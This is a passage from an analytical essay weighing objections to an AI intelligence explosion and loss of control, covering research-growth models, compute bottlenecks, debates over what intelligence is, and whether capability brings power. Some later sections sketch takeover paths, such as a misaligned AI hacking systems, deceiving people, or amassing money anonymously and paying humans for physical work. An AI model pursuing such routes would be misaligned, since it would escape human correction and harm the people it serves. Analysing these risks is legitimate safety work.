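The speed of an acceleration would depend partly on the starting pace. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months, which is about a sixfold increase a year. The table starts from that pace and assumes that AI already does all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed.

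| | Accelerating case | Fading case |
|---|---|---|
| λ (effect of more researchers) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| β (how fast ideas get harder) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Returns to research effort, λ/β | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Change in pace | Ten times faster after about 2.5 years | Half as fast after about 5.6 years |
| Rise in efficiency by then | 100,000-fold | About 1,000-fold |

In the accelerating case, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2, so A has to increase 100,000-fold for the growth rate to rise tenfold. In the fading case, the growth rate is proportional to A^−0.1, so it halves when A increases 1,024-fold.

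In the accelerating case, the feedback loop produces a 100,000-fold gain in 2.5 years, compared with about 6.4 years at the original pace. Most of the speedup comes toward the end, when a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. A few months later, at about 2.8 years, A reaches infinity in the equation, so the model must fail before then.

Chan and colleagues calculate a faster acceleration, with the pace rising tenfold in about a year and a half. Their ratio of λ to β is lower, at about 1.4, but both exponents are larger, at 1.40 and 1.01. The gap between the exponents determines how much efficiency has to rise to reach that pace, and theirs requires a rise of about 360-fold. However, a λ above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles progress, whereas Ord caps λ at 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Scaling both exponents down until λ is 1 keeps the ratio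 the same but increases the required rise in efficiency to about 4,000-fold and the time to about 1.8 years.

Nobody knows whether gains of this size are available. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A 100,000-fold gain would be more than a hundred times larger. Some parts of the process also have clear limits. For example, if low-level code already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, it can only get twice as fast. Ord adds that the best possible neural network may be much less efficient than the best possible algorithm of any kind, so a process that only improves neural networks could stall early.

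If efficiency could rise only a thousandfold, the accelerating case would reach about four times the starting pace after two years and then run out of improvements. It would have made slightly less than four years of progress in two, which is a large speedup but hardly compresses years into months. A full explosion requires either a lot of room for improvement or a λ well above β.

### What past research suggests

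Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated λ/β for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting published papers and compared its growth with the growth of software efficiency. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9, all in the range where growth accelerates. The uncertainty is large. The 90 percent interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for the other two areas start at 0.7 and 0.4, so they also include values at which growth would fade.

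Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in these figures. Counting the papers in one area misses ideas that come from another, and language models use techniques that owe a lot to computer vision. The researchers had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume that it was constant. They also apply the equation far outside its usual range. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, but an AI workforce might grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Taken literally, it implies that an infinite workforce could make infinite progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run.

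Chan and colleagues add that computing grew very quickly over the period these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from bigger computers. If so, the estimates are too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. The transformer, for example, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. The estimates could also be too low, since most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

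Ho and Whitfill also estimated λ/β using OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025 instead of paper counts. The result was about 0.96, just below the threshold. Their adjustment for fixed computing matters more than any single estimate. About two thirds of research spending goes on computing. If that share reflects how much computing contributes, and only the number of AI researchers grows while the chips stay fixed, every estimate of λ/β falls to about a third of its value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

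Chan and colleagues rely on the unadjusted range and treat computing as a separate friction. This is a reasonable way to organize the evidence, but it means the main evidence for acceleration holds only if AI researchers do not need many more chips.

### Whether researchers can make up for scarce chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more labor can largely make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, research needs both, and the scarcer one limits progress no matter how much there is of the other. Either case is plausible for AI research. Better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, but at some point they have to test their ideas, which requires computing.

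The elasticity of substitution between labor and computing makes a very large difference. Suppose the two have equal weight in research, and labor rises a thousandfold while computing stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, research effort only doubles, and even unlimited labor could not raise it further. Research effort rises about 32-fold at an elasticity of 1 and about 266-fold at an elasticity of 2.

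Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor from what AI companies bought. They collected data on staff, wages, computing and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during that time. A company that can easily replace labor with computing would respond by buying far more computing per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions would barely change the mix.

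In the simplest version of this test, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labor and computing can easily substitute for each other. They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

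Under the first result, an explosion is still possible if λ/β is above 1, but the second result all but rules out an explosion driven by software alone. With an elasticity below 1, progress could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this condition implausible because human researchers could then have started an explosion by themselves.

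The data are not good enough to show which version is right. The companies do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, in which experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

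The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones. If experiments at a thousandth of full size were good enough, a company could run a thousand times as many. But a one-time gain wouldn't remove the bottleneck. As the AI workforce grew, it would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, which it might or might not manage.

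Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* suggests another way around the shortage of computing. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both might keep getting faster. Chan and colleagues accept that efficiency is rising but note that the computing needed for experiments and for full training runs falls in the same proportion. A company with a fixed number of chips could still run only as many full-sized experiments as before.

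Even a real bottleneck might take effect late. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought considers a case in which the elasticity is about 0.83, so scarce computing eventually holds research back. In that case, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would still make software progress about 30 times faster. An elasticity below 1 therefore rules out a large acceleration only if it is far enough below 1.

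### Tasks that only people can do

The growth equation assumes that AI already does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, people always keep some share of the tasks, and the outcome depends on how quickly that share shrinks.

Progress then has to meet two conditions. AI has to learn new tasks quickly, or the work still left to humans will slow everything else down, as Thorstad expects. It also has to run on less computing power. If AI learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, a company would spread the same chips over more tasks without gaining a larger workforce. Research effort has a separate rate of return for each condition, and the lower of the two determines the long-run result.

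Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the share of work done by people is shrinking. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. The estimated returns are about 3.5 for learning new tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations, which suggests that tasks only people can do are not the most likely obstacle.

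That conclusion depends on treating a task's length as a measure of its difficulty. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. But deciding which problem to work on may take only an afternoon, and Narayanan argued that such tasks, however short, are hard to automate because nobody can specify them well.

The figure of 1.07 is also sensitive to how research input is measured. Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff alone. Dividing it by the combined growth of staff and computing that Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures imply would give about 0.8. For comparison, Tadepalli lists an earlier estimate of 0.83, with a range of about 0.5 to 1.1, from a study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and two colleagues. The model's simulations, including those that end in an explosion, also assume that no shortage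 of chips for experiments or training would slow progress.

### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems come in generations. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes, and argues that economists have neglected it.

Ord illustrates the importance of generation time with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers do all the work of making faster computers, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years. The computers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so speed becomes infinite at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord shows that the shrinking generation time makes this possible. If every generation takes at least some minimum time,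 only finitely many can occur before any given date, so progress cannot become infinite by then, however large each improvement is. It can still grow faster than exponentially.

A single long training run can take three months. If every generation took that long, each would have to be nearly 90 times as efficient as the one before for the accelerating case in the table to reach its tenfold pace. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, or by using efficiency gains to shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

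Ord notes that some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself. But these loops affect a small part of what makes AI better, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly. Designing new chip-making technology, by contrast, takes decades. He thinks a plausible explosion would begin with accelerating growth while automation shortens the cycles, continue with very fast but steady exponential growth once the cycles cannot get any shorter, and end in a plateau.

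This makes an explosion hard to recognize while it is happening. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 would be alarming, but it would not show that a singularity was coming. No measurement over a limited period could prove or exclude one. Ord suggests that governments should require AI companies to report their generation times.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, economists at METR and several universities, tried to estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop from researchers' productivity. They measured AI ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. They roughly estimated that progress would accelerate without more people or chips if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

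Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with reports from Anthropic, whose staff estimated in the spring of 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which means the loop was probably even weaker. But they also think each point is adding more than it used to, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A loop below the threshold is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, because the company's staff and computing were still growing.

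Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of its own development than with others. Progress could then come in spurts, with AI rapidly improving one part until another held it back. An acceleration might also be limited to work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, while fields such as biology still needed slow and expensive experiments. AI could get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most other work, unless it discovered a way to learn that also worked in other fields.

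A shortage of chips need not be permanent either, because better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. This loop is slower than the software loop and depends on construction and politics. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

While chips were scarce, AI progress would depend more on better software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software and computing each accounted for half of recent progress. If so, once computing stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep AI progressing at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many recent algorithms help most in large training runs, so some of the gains from software might stop too.

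### Acceleration without a singularity

Many of the arguments above count against a singularity, in which progress becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects one. The dangers described by Chan and colleagues would require only a few years in which AI improves much faster than people can respond. Ord gives the example of a steady tenfold speedup, which would bring a decade of progress each year without changing the shape of the growth curve.

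Even with returns below 1, there could be a burst of rapid progress. The fading case in the table starts from today's pace, but replacing human researchers with a much larger AI workforce would first cause a jump in that pace. If the workforce grew a thousandfold and λ was 0.3, progress would become about eight times faster. It would then slow to four times the old pace over about eight months. By then, efficiency would have risen a thousandfold, if that much improvement was available.

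A severe shortage of computing would prevent most of this. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the same workforce would only double research effort, and progress would speed up by about a quarter. Scarce computing is therefore a stronger objection to a dangerous acceleration than diminishing returns, which might only make the acceleration brief. The evidence on this objection is also the most divided, since Whitfill and Wu's two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

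The jump could be gentler than this calculation suggests, because companies are automating research gradually and the workforce would not grow a thousandfold overnight. Thorstad also makes the good point that if growth is slower than Bostrom imagined, rivals and governments would have more time to react, and it would be harder for a single system to get far ahead of everyone else. Anyone who still expects people to lose control would then have to explain how less overwhelming AI systems could cause that.

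## Whether intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising

Faster progress leads to loss of control only if it produces AI far beyond people in the abilities that bring power (premise 3). Some skeptics think that when advocates describe such AI as "far more intelligent than people", the phrase has no clear meaning, because intelligence is not one thing that a system can have more and more of.

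### Pinker on intelligence as a mechanism

Pinker explained this objection at length in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange on the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. His argument is roughly this:

1. Whether a strategy is intelligent depends on the goal and the environment.
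2. Goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so they have to be built into a system from outside.
3. No physical system knows everything about its world, so it has to learn from observation and experiment.
4. Therefore there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and no general intelligence that could grow into a superintelligence.

Whether a basketball strategy is smart depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose. Pinker called the phrase "smarter than humans in every way" circular, because it doesn't explain what "smarter" means. He expected engineers to keep building better gadgets, each for its own job, and asked why anyone would care whether the best self-driving system was also a good babysitter.

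The premises support the first half of the conclusion better than the second. If different goals require different skills, no single number can measure how intelligent a system is. But that doesn't limit how many skills one system can have, or how good it can be at each.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, and instead described an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, with thousands of copies of each. He thought most people would call these systems superintelligent, whatever the definition. They are possible in principle if thinking is a kind of computation, as Pinker also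 believes.

Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein." Einstein's solution to the threat of war was a world government, and reaching that idea in seconds would not have made it better. Pinker also argued that speed helps little in the search for scientific theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra element doubles the number of candidates, a searcher a thousand times faster can handle theories with only about ten more elements.

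Aaronson replied that the example already includes Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through all those candidates, and the extra speed adds to that talent. This seems right. Pinker's point about Einstein's weak subjects also loses force once the AI includes experts in other subjects. His stronger point is that experiments would still take time, but this limits what such an AI could achieve without making the idea of it incoherent.

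The example doesn't show that anyone will build such a system. Aaronson accepted that someone could believe, without contradiction, that AI research had made no progress toward one. He only wanted to establish that the remaining question was about engineering, and he succeeded.

### Chollet on minds and their situations

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made a different version of the objection in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He was attacking the idea of a "brain in jar" that could become arbitrarily intelligent regardless of its situation. His argument can be put like this:

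1. A problem-solving method is good or bad only in relation to particular problems.
2. Every intelligent system we know of is specialized. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human at being human.
3. Human intelligence also depends on a human body and a human culture. Children who grow up in the wild do not learn language or develop normal human abilities.
4. Therefore no mind can raise its own intelligence without limit by redesigning its brain.

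To support the first premise, Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, pointed out in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any order. If every sequence of coin flips is equally likely, seeing a thousand heads in a row doesn't help predict the next flip. In our world, the past is a guide to the future, so some methods work on far more problems than others.

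Yudkowsky illustrated this with rules for predicting a coin. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. A rule devised by Thomas Bayes and named after Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of heads as

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at about two thirds. Within a couple of hundred flips, it does nearly as well as the first rule on the 73 percent coin, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person is even more flexible. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, a person notices the pattern and can predict each flip, while Laplace's rule still gives heads a one-in-three chance.

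Some problem-solvers are more general than others, even though none is good at everything. Humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, which nothing in their evolution prepared them for. Yudkowsky's ranking of problem-solvers by generality is informal and has no unit, but on this point the argument for an intelligence explosion requires only that a system could exceed humans in generality roughly as much as humans exceed octopuses.

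On culture, Yudkowsky replied that human children have always grown up among other people, so evolution did not select for brains that could do without them. He therefore saw the human need for culture as little evidence about what engineers could design. He compared two of DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo started with a large store of human games, but less than two years later AlphaGo Zero became far better than any human after three days of playing only against itself.

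Go is a favorable case because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who won. Language models are a better test of Chollet's claim. He was partly right about them, since they get most of their abilities from human culture, in the form of text. But one model can learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so depending on culture does not limit it to the level of an individual human.

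Chollet also observed that very high intelligence alone has rarely given individuals great influence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed in a 2017 blog post, but argued that simulating a larger and faster population of average people would still speed up science. Chan and colleagues similarly describe an explosion driven by millions of AI researchers who share their results. Chollet's objection is much weaker against such a research community than against a single isolated mind.

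### A calculator, a company and an AI that is better at everything

The strongest example for Pinker's argument is a pocket calculator, which is far better than any human at arithmetic and useless for everything else. Whether it is smarter than a person depends on the task, and making it a million times faster would not make it any better at conversation.

A large aircraft manufacturer is harder to fit into Pinker's picture. It can design and build an airliner, which no individual could do, but it's worse than an individual at making a decision in ten seconds or comforting a child. It has no IQ, and its abilities come from thousands of people and machines, each good at a few things. Yet it can outcompete any person working alone across a wide range of activities. If engineers connected enough of Pinker's specialized gadgets, they might get something similar, and whether anyone called it intelligent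 would not matter much.

Finally, imagine an AI that does better than the best humans at every separate ability anyone cares to test. To see why the lack of a single scale doesn't rule this out, suppose someone scores an AI and a person on several abilities and combines the scores into a total:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a score for one ability, and each w is a positive weight for how much that ability counts. Suppose the AI gets 95 in mathematics and 30 in practical work, and the person gets 60 in both. With equal weights the AI is slightly ahead, but if practical work counts double, the person wins easily. Neither choice of weights is the correct one, so Pinker is right that there may be no fact about which of them is more intelligent.

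But if the AI gets 95 and 70, it scores higher overall with any positive weights. We only need to know that it is better at each task, not by how much. This also answers the charge of circularity, because "smarter in every way" now means doing better on every task in a list, so we can drop the word "smarter".

Pinker could reply that the list of possible tasks is endless, or that a design that is good for one task must be bad for another. The first reply overlooks that premise 3 concerns only abilities that bring power, and an AI could surpass people at those while being worse at others, such as identifying wines. The second would matter if the AI had to be a single mechanism, but it could have many, like the aircraft manufacturer.

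### The exchange between Alexander and Pinker

The objection reached a much wider audience in the autumn of 2026. On September 20, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, publicly challenged Pinker to a debate. Alexander had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers staged debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He also restated his case, including his claims that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting.

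Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on October 6 that the argument relies only on the ordinary, non-philosophical sense of "intelligent," in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. Alexander accepts that the improvement will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to think it will do so at today's level or just short of the human level. On this view, some future model will be more intelligent than people.

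The lack of a reason to put the ceiling on intelligence at human level is not a reason to put it far higher. A skeptic could also suggest that the ceiling is near human level because language models learn mainly by imitating what people have written. This argument was stronger before companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a model's answers to resemble human ones. Models have already gone beyond existing human work in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, but the argument still applies in areas where it can't.

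Even a ceiling at exactly the human level would be less reassuring than it sounds, because a company could run many copies of a human-level system at high speed, as in Aaronson's example.

Alexander then answered the charge of treating intelligence as a mysterious substance by pointing to general factors of ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a statistical quantity called *g*, which underlies IQ tests. He cited studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds, as well as differences in general ability between species. Among AI models, too, those that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and predicting political events, often without special training in these skills.

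In 2022, Pinker accepted that *g* is real but compared it to horsepower, which is a useful measure of a car and does not explain how the car moves. The comparison is a good one. Evidence from AI needs particular care, because models' scores could rise together even if the skills being tested had little to do with one another. Newer models have more computing power, more data and better training methods all at once. Similarly, newer phones have better cameras, screens and batteries than older ones, so all three are correlated across generations of phones without being one underlying quantity.

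Skills that improve without anyone training them are better evidence of a common cause. A correlation that also held among models of the same age and cost would be stronger evidence still. For premise 3, however, it is enough that the abilities keep rising together, for whatever reason. The cause matters mainly for forecasting, because if abilities have separate causes, one can stall while others keep improving.

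Pinker (2026) replied on November 23 with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a much longer essay. Alexander had written that he wanted to read Pinker's sentences aloud on a stage and ask "Really?" after each one, so Pinker asked the same of *AI 2027*. Pinker kept his view of intelligence, and a satirical review of the exchange, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), gives him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir.

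Pinker's essay also treats the arrival of a truly superhuman AI as the first of six things that would all have to happen before AI could wipe out humanity. He describes this AI by what it could do, such as inventing new weapons by itself, which fits his view that intelligence is always the ability to do something in particular. In 2022 he called the concept of general intelligence meaningless, but an AI that can perform specific feats is a meaningful idea, so the dispute becomes how likely such an AI is.

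### What remains of the objection

The objection succeeds against some claims about amounts of intelligence. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, recalls that the psychologist Edwin Boring conceded in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test." The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence. Brock argues that, whatever intelligence is, nobody has justified the assumption that it comes in quantities. The philosopher Tim Crane takes a similar position in an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*.

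An IQ score shows how a person ranks among other people, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. An IQ of 10,000 has no obvious meaning. Calculations like Chalmers's, in which each generation of AI is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, need a unit of intelligence that nobody has defined.

The economic models of an intelligence explosion mostly avoid this problem, because they measure software efficiency rather than intelligence. But a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency would not make an AI 100,000 times as smart, and somebody still has to work out what the gain would allow the AI to do.

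AI researchers rank models on single scales, and these rankings are useful but depend on the choice of tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index but was three points behind on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Both indexes would put either model far above GPT-3, so the choice of index matters mainly when models are close in ability.

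### Pinker's predictions about language models

Alexander accuses Pinker of predicting since 2019 that AI would not get much more intelligent than it already was. The 2022 exchange is the best place to check this because Pinker gave reasons there as well as a forecast.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected silly mistakes by GPT-3 and its predecessor. In one test, a model had to say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes. Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought huge training sets could at best make up for the models' lack of an internal picture of the world. Alexander was right. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem.

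Pinker also wrote in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles and legal briefs, except to show off its abilities. He thought this was because the program had no way to represent what a person meant to say. People now use language models for all of these tasks. In 2023 he noted that models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening must also have been alive in the afternoon. He also doubted that the technology would improve exponentially, but models' time horizons have grown exponentially since then.

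The forecasts have a poor record, though they were more hedged than Alexander suggests. Pinker admitted in 2022 that the models had already proved his intuitions about what a large network could do wrong. He also said that avoiding the blunders would not prove that models think as people do or are approaching general intelligence. Better models do not refute his argument about human language, which is that GPT-3 learned from half a trillion words, the equivalent of about 10,000 years of speech, while a child becomes fairly fluent in three years.

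The failed forecasts are compatible with the view that intelligence is a mechanism, but they show how hard it is to use that view to predict what a mechanism will be unable to do. Pinker named two limits in 2022 that sounded built into language models, but neither stopped later models from doing the tasks he had in mind. He also expected separate gadgets for different tasks, and that prediction has done badly, since the same models now translate, write programs, draft letters and prove theorems.

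### Uneven abilities in 2026

In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Yet models of the same autumn still failed at much more ordinary work, such as editing Patel's videos or designing useful tests for METR.

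We would expect any person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis to be able to learn video editing in a few weeks. We can't make the same inference about AI, and Pinker's account fits this better than the idea of a single rising quantity does. Even if a model produces a famous proof or overtakes mathematicians, we learn little about its other abilities, such as whether it can run a business.

However, the gaps don't show that progress is about to stop. Adding up trophies was once one of these gaps. A model's weaknesses at any given time are evidence of which abilities developed late, and Alexander can fairly say that newer models have gained many abilities that earlier ones lacked. But the record doesn't justify confidence that every remaining gap will close in the same way, especially in work that is hard to score.

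While AI remains bad at some essential part of research or planning, people have to do that part and may notice if something is wrong. But uneven ability is not necessarily safe. A system that could break into computers and deceive people better than any human might be dangerous even if it never learned other skills, such as video editing.

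## Whether greater intelligence would give AI power over people

Even if AI outperformed people at planning, persuasion, hacking and invention, it would have to turn those abilities into control over money, machines and institutions before it could escape correction. Several skeptics who expect AI to keep improving doubt that it would gain that control.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment. People today have far more of it than people in the Stone Age, although human brains have barely changed. The difference comes from accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions, and AI adds to those tools.

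Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. For people to lose control, capable systems would have to gain a great deal of power and then use it against them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from gaining that power, while researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can and so concentrate on giving AI good aims.

Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, also attributes human power to the discoveries that a society shares and accumulates. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Grace argues that an AI twice as smart as any human would not get technology twice as good, because one mind adds almost nothing to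 the total. Even with John von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years.

This is a good reason to doubt that a single AI somewhat smarter than a person could overpower humanity. It is less reassuring about the millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues describe, who would be more like Bob's society than like Alice. Grace herself guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating. She thinks the outcome probably depends on the total amount of AI thinking and how much of it serves the AI's own aims. AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million modern civilizations probably could.

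Like Chollet, Grace notes that high intelligence alone rarely brings people great power. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of domination. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, answers that powerful people get around their own limits by hiring physicists. That is true, but it also supports Grace's point, since the physicists work for the people who hold power.

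Large corporations can do far more than any individual, pursue profit rather than human welfare, and seek power. Grace points out that much of the argument about AI would apply to them too, yet people mostly keep them under control. One reason may be that their employees can refuse orders, resign or talk to the police, which an AI workforce might not do.

### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who can use AI. If people get every new capability as a tool, AI may never get far ahead of them. Grace gives the example of an AI artist. It would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator.

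After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, and argued for years that they could beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as unusual because it rewards speed of calculation, which matters little in most work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* offers the prediction of protein structures as a counterexample. Accuracy had stalled at about 40 percent before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90, and more time to think would probably not have closed that gap.

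The comparison also assumes that the AI on the human side is trustworthy. A company with a loyal AI might withstand an equally capable hostile AI. But if the company's own best system is misaligned, it has to rely on weaker tools. So this objection to premise 3 works only if premise 4 is false for at least some of the most capable systems.

### Obstacles outside the machine

AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, in which better driving let developers collect better data. This took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits on the speed of progress wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organizations, from drug testing to economic policy.

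They also stress tacit knowledge, the know-how that organizations never write down. An AI would have to acquire it on the job, perhaps separately in each organization. Adoption takes time as well. Electricity did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

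An AI also needs physical resources such as chips and electricity, and for many purposes laboratories and factories, all of which belong to somebody else. Grace observes that AI systems cannot vote and do not draw wages, so the income from their work goes to their owners. A reader of the political commentator Richard Hanania suggested that an AI could become rich anonymously, as Bitcoin's unknown inventor Satoshi Nakamoto did, and pay people online to do physical jobs. This might work for small jobs, but a chip factory would be much harder to build in secret.

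Some of these obstacles would not hold back a misaligned AI. The time cells take to grow limits anyone running an experiment, but safety trials, licenses and cautious customers slow down only those who need permission. A system breaking into computers does not need a regulator's approval, and it can often practice on a copy of the software. The obstacles therefore limit hacking much less than they limit the rapid invention of new physical technology.

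In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. That is right, but people can remove some of these limits by giving AI more access.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Extra intelligence may not help at all with some problems. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (February 2023), Hanania argued that this is true of most problems. Some, such as understanding five times five, are so easy that being smarter doesn't help. Others are too hard for any amount of intelligence, and his example was persuading Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and dream of playing for the Kansas City Chiefs. Hanania described himself as a complete novice on AI and asked readers to correct him.

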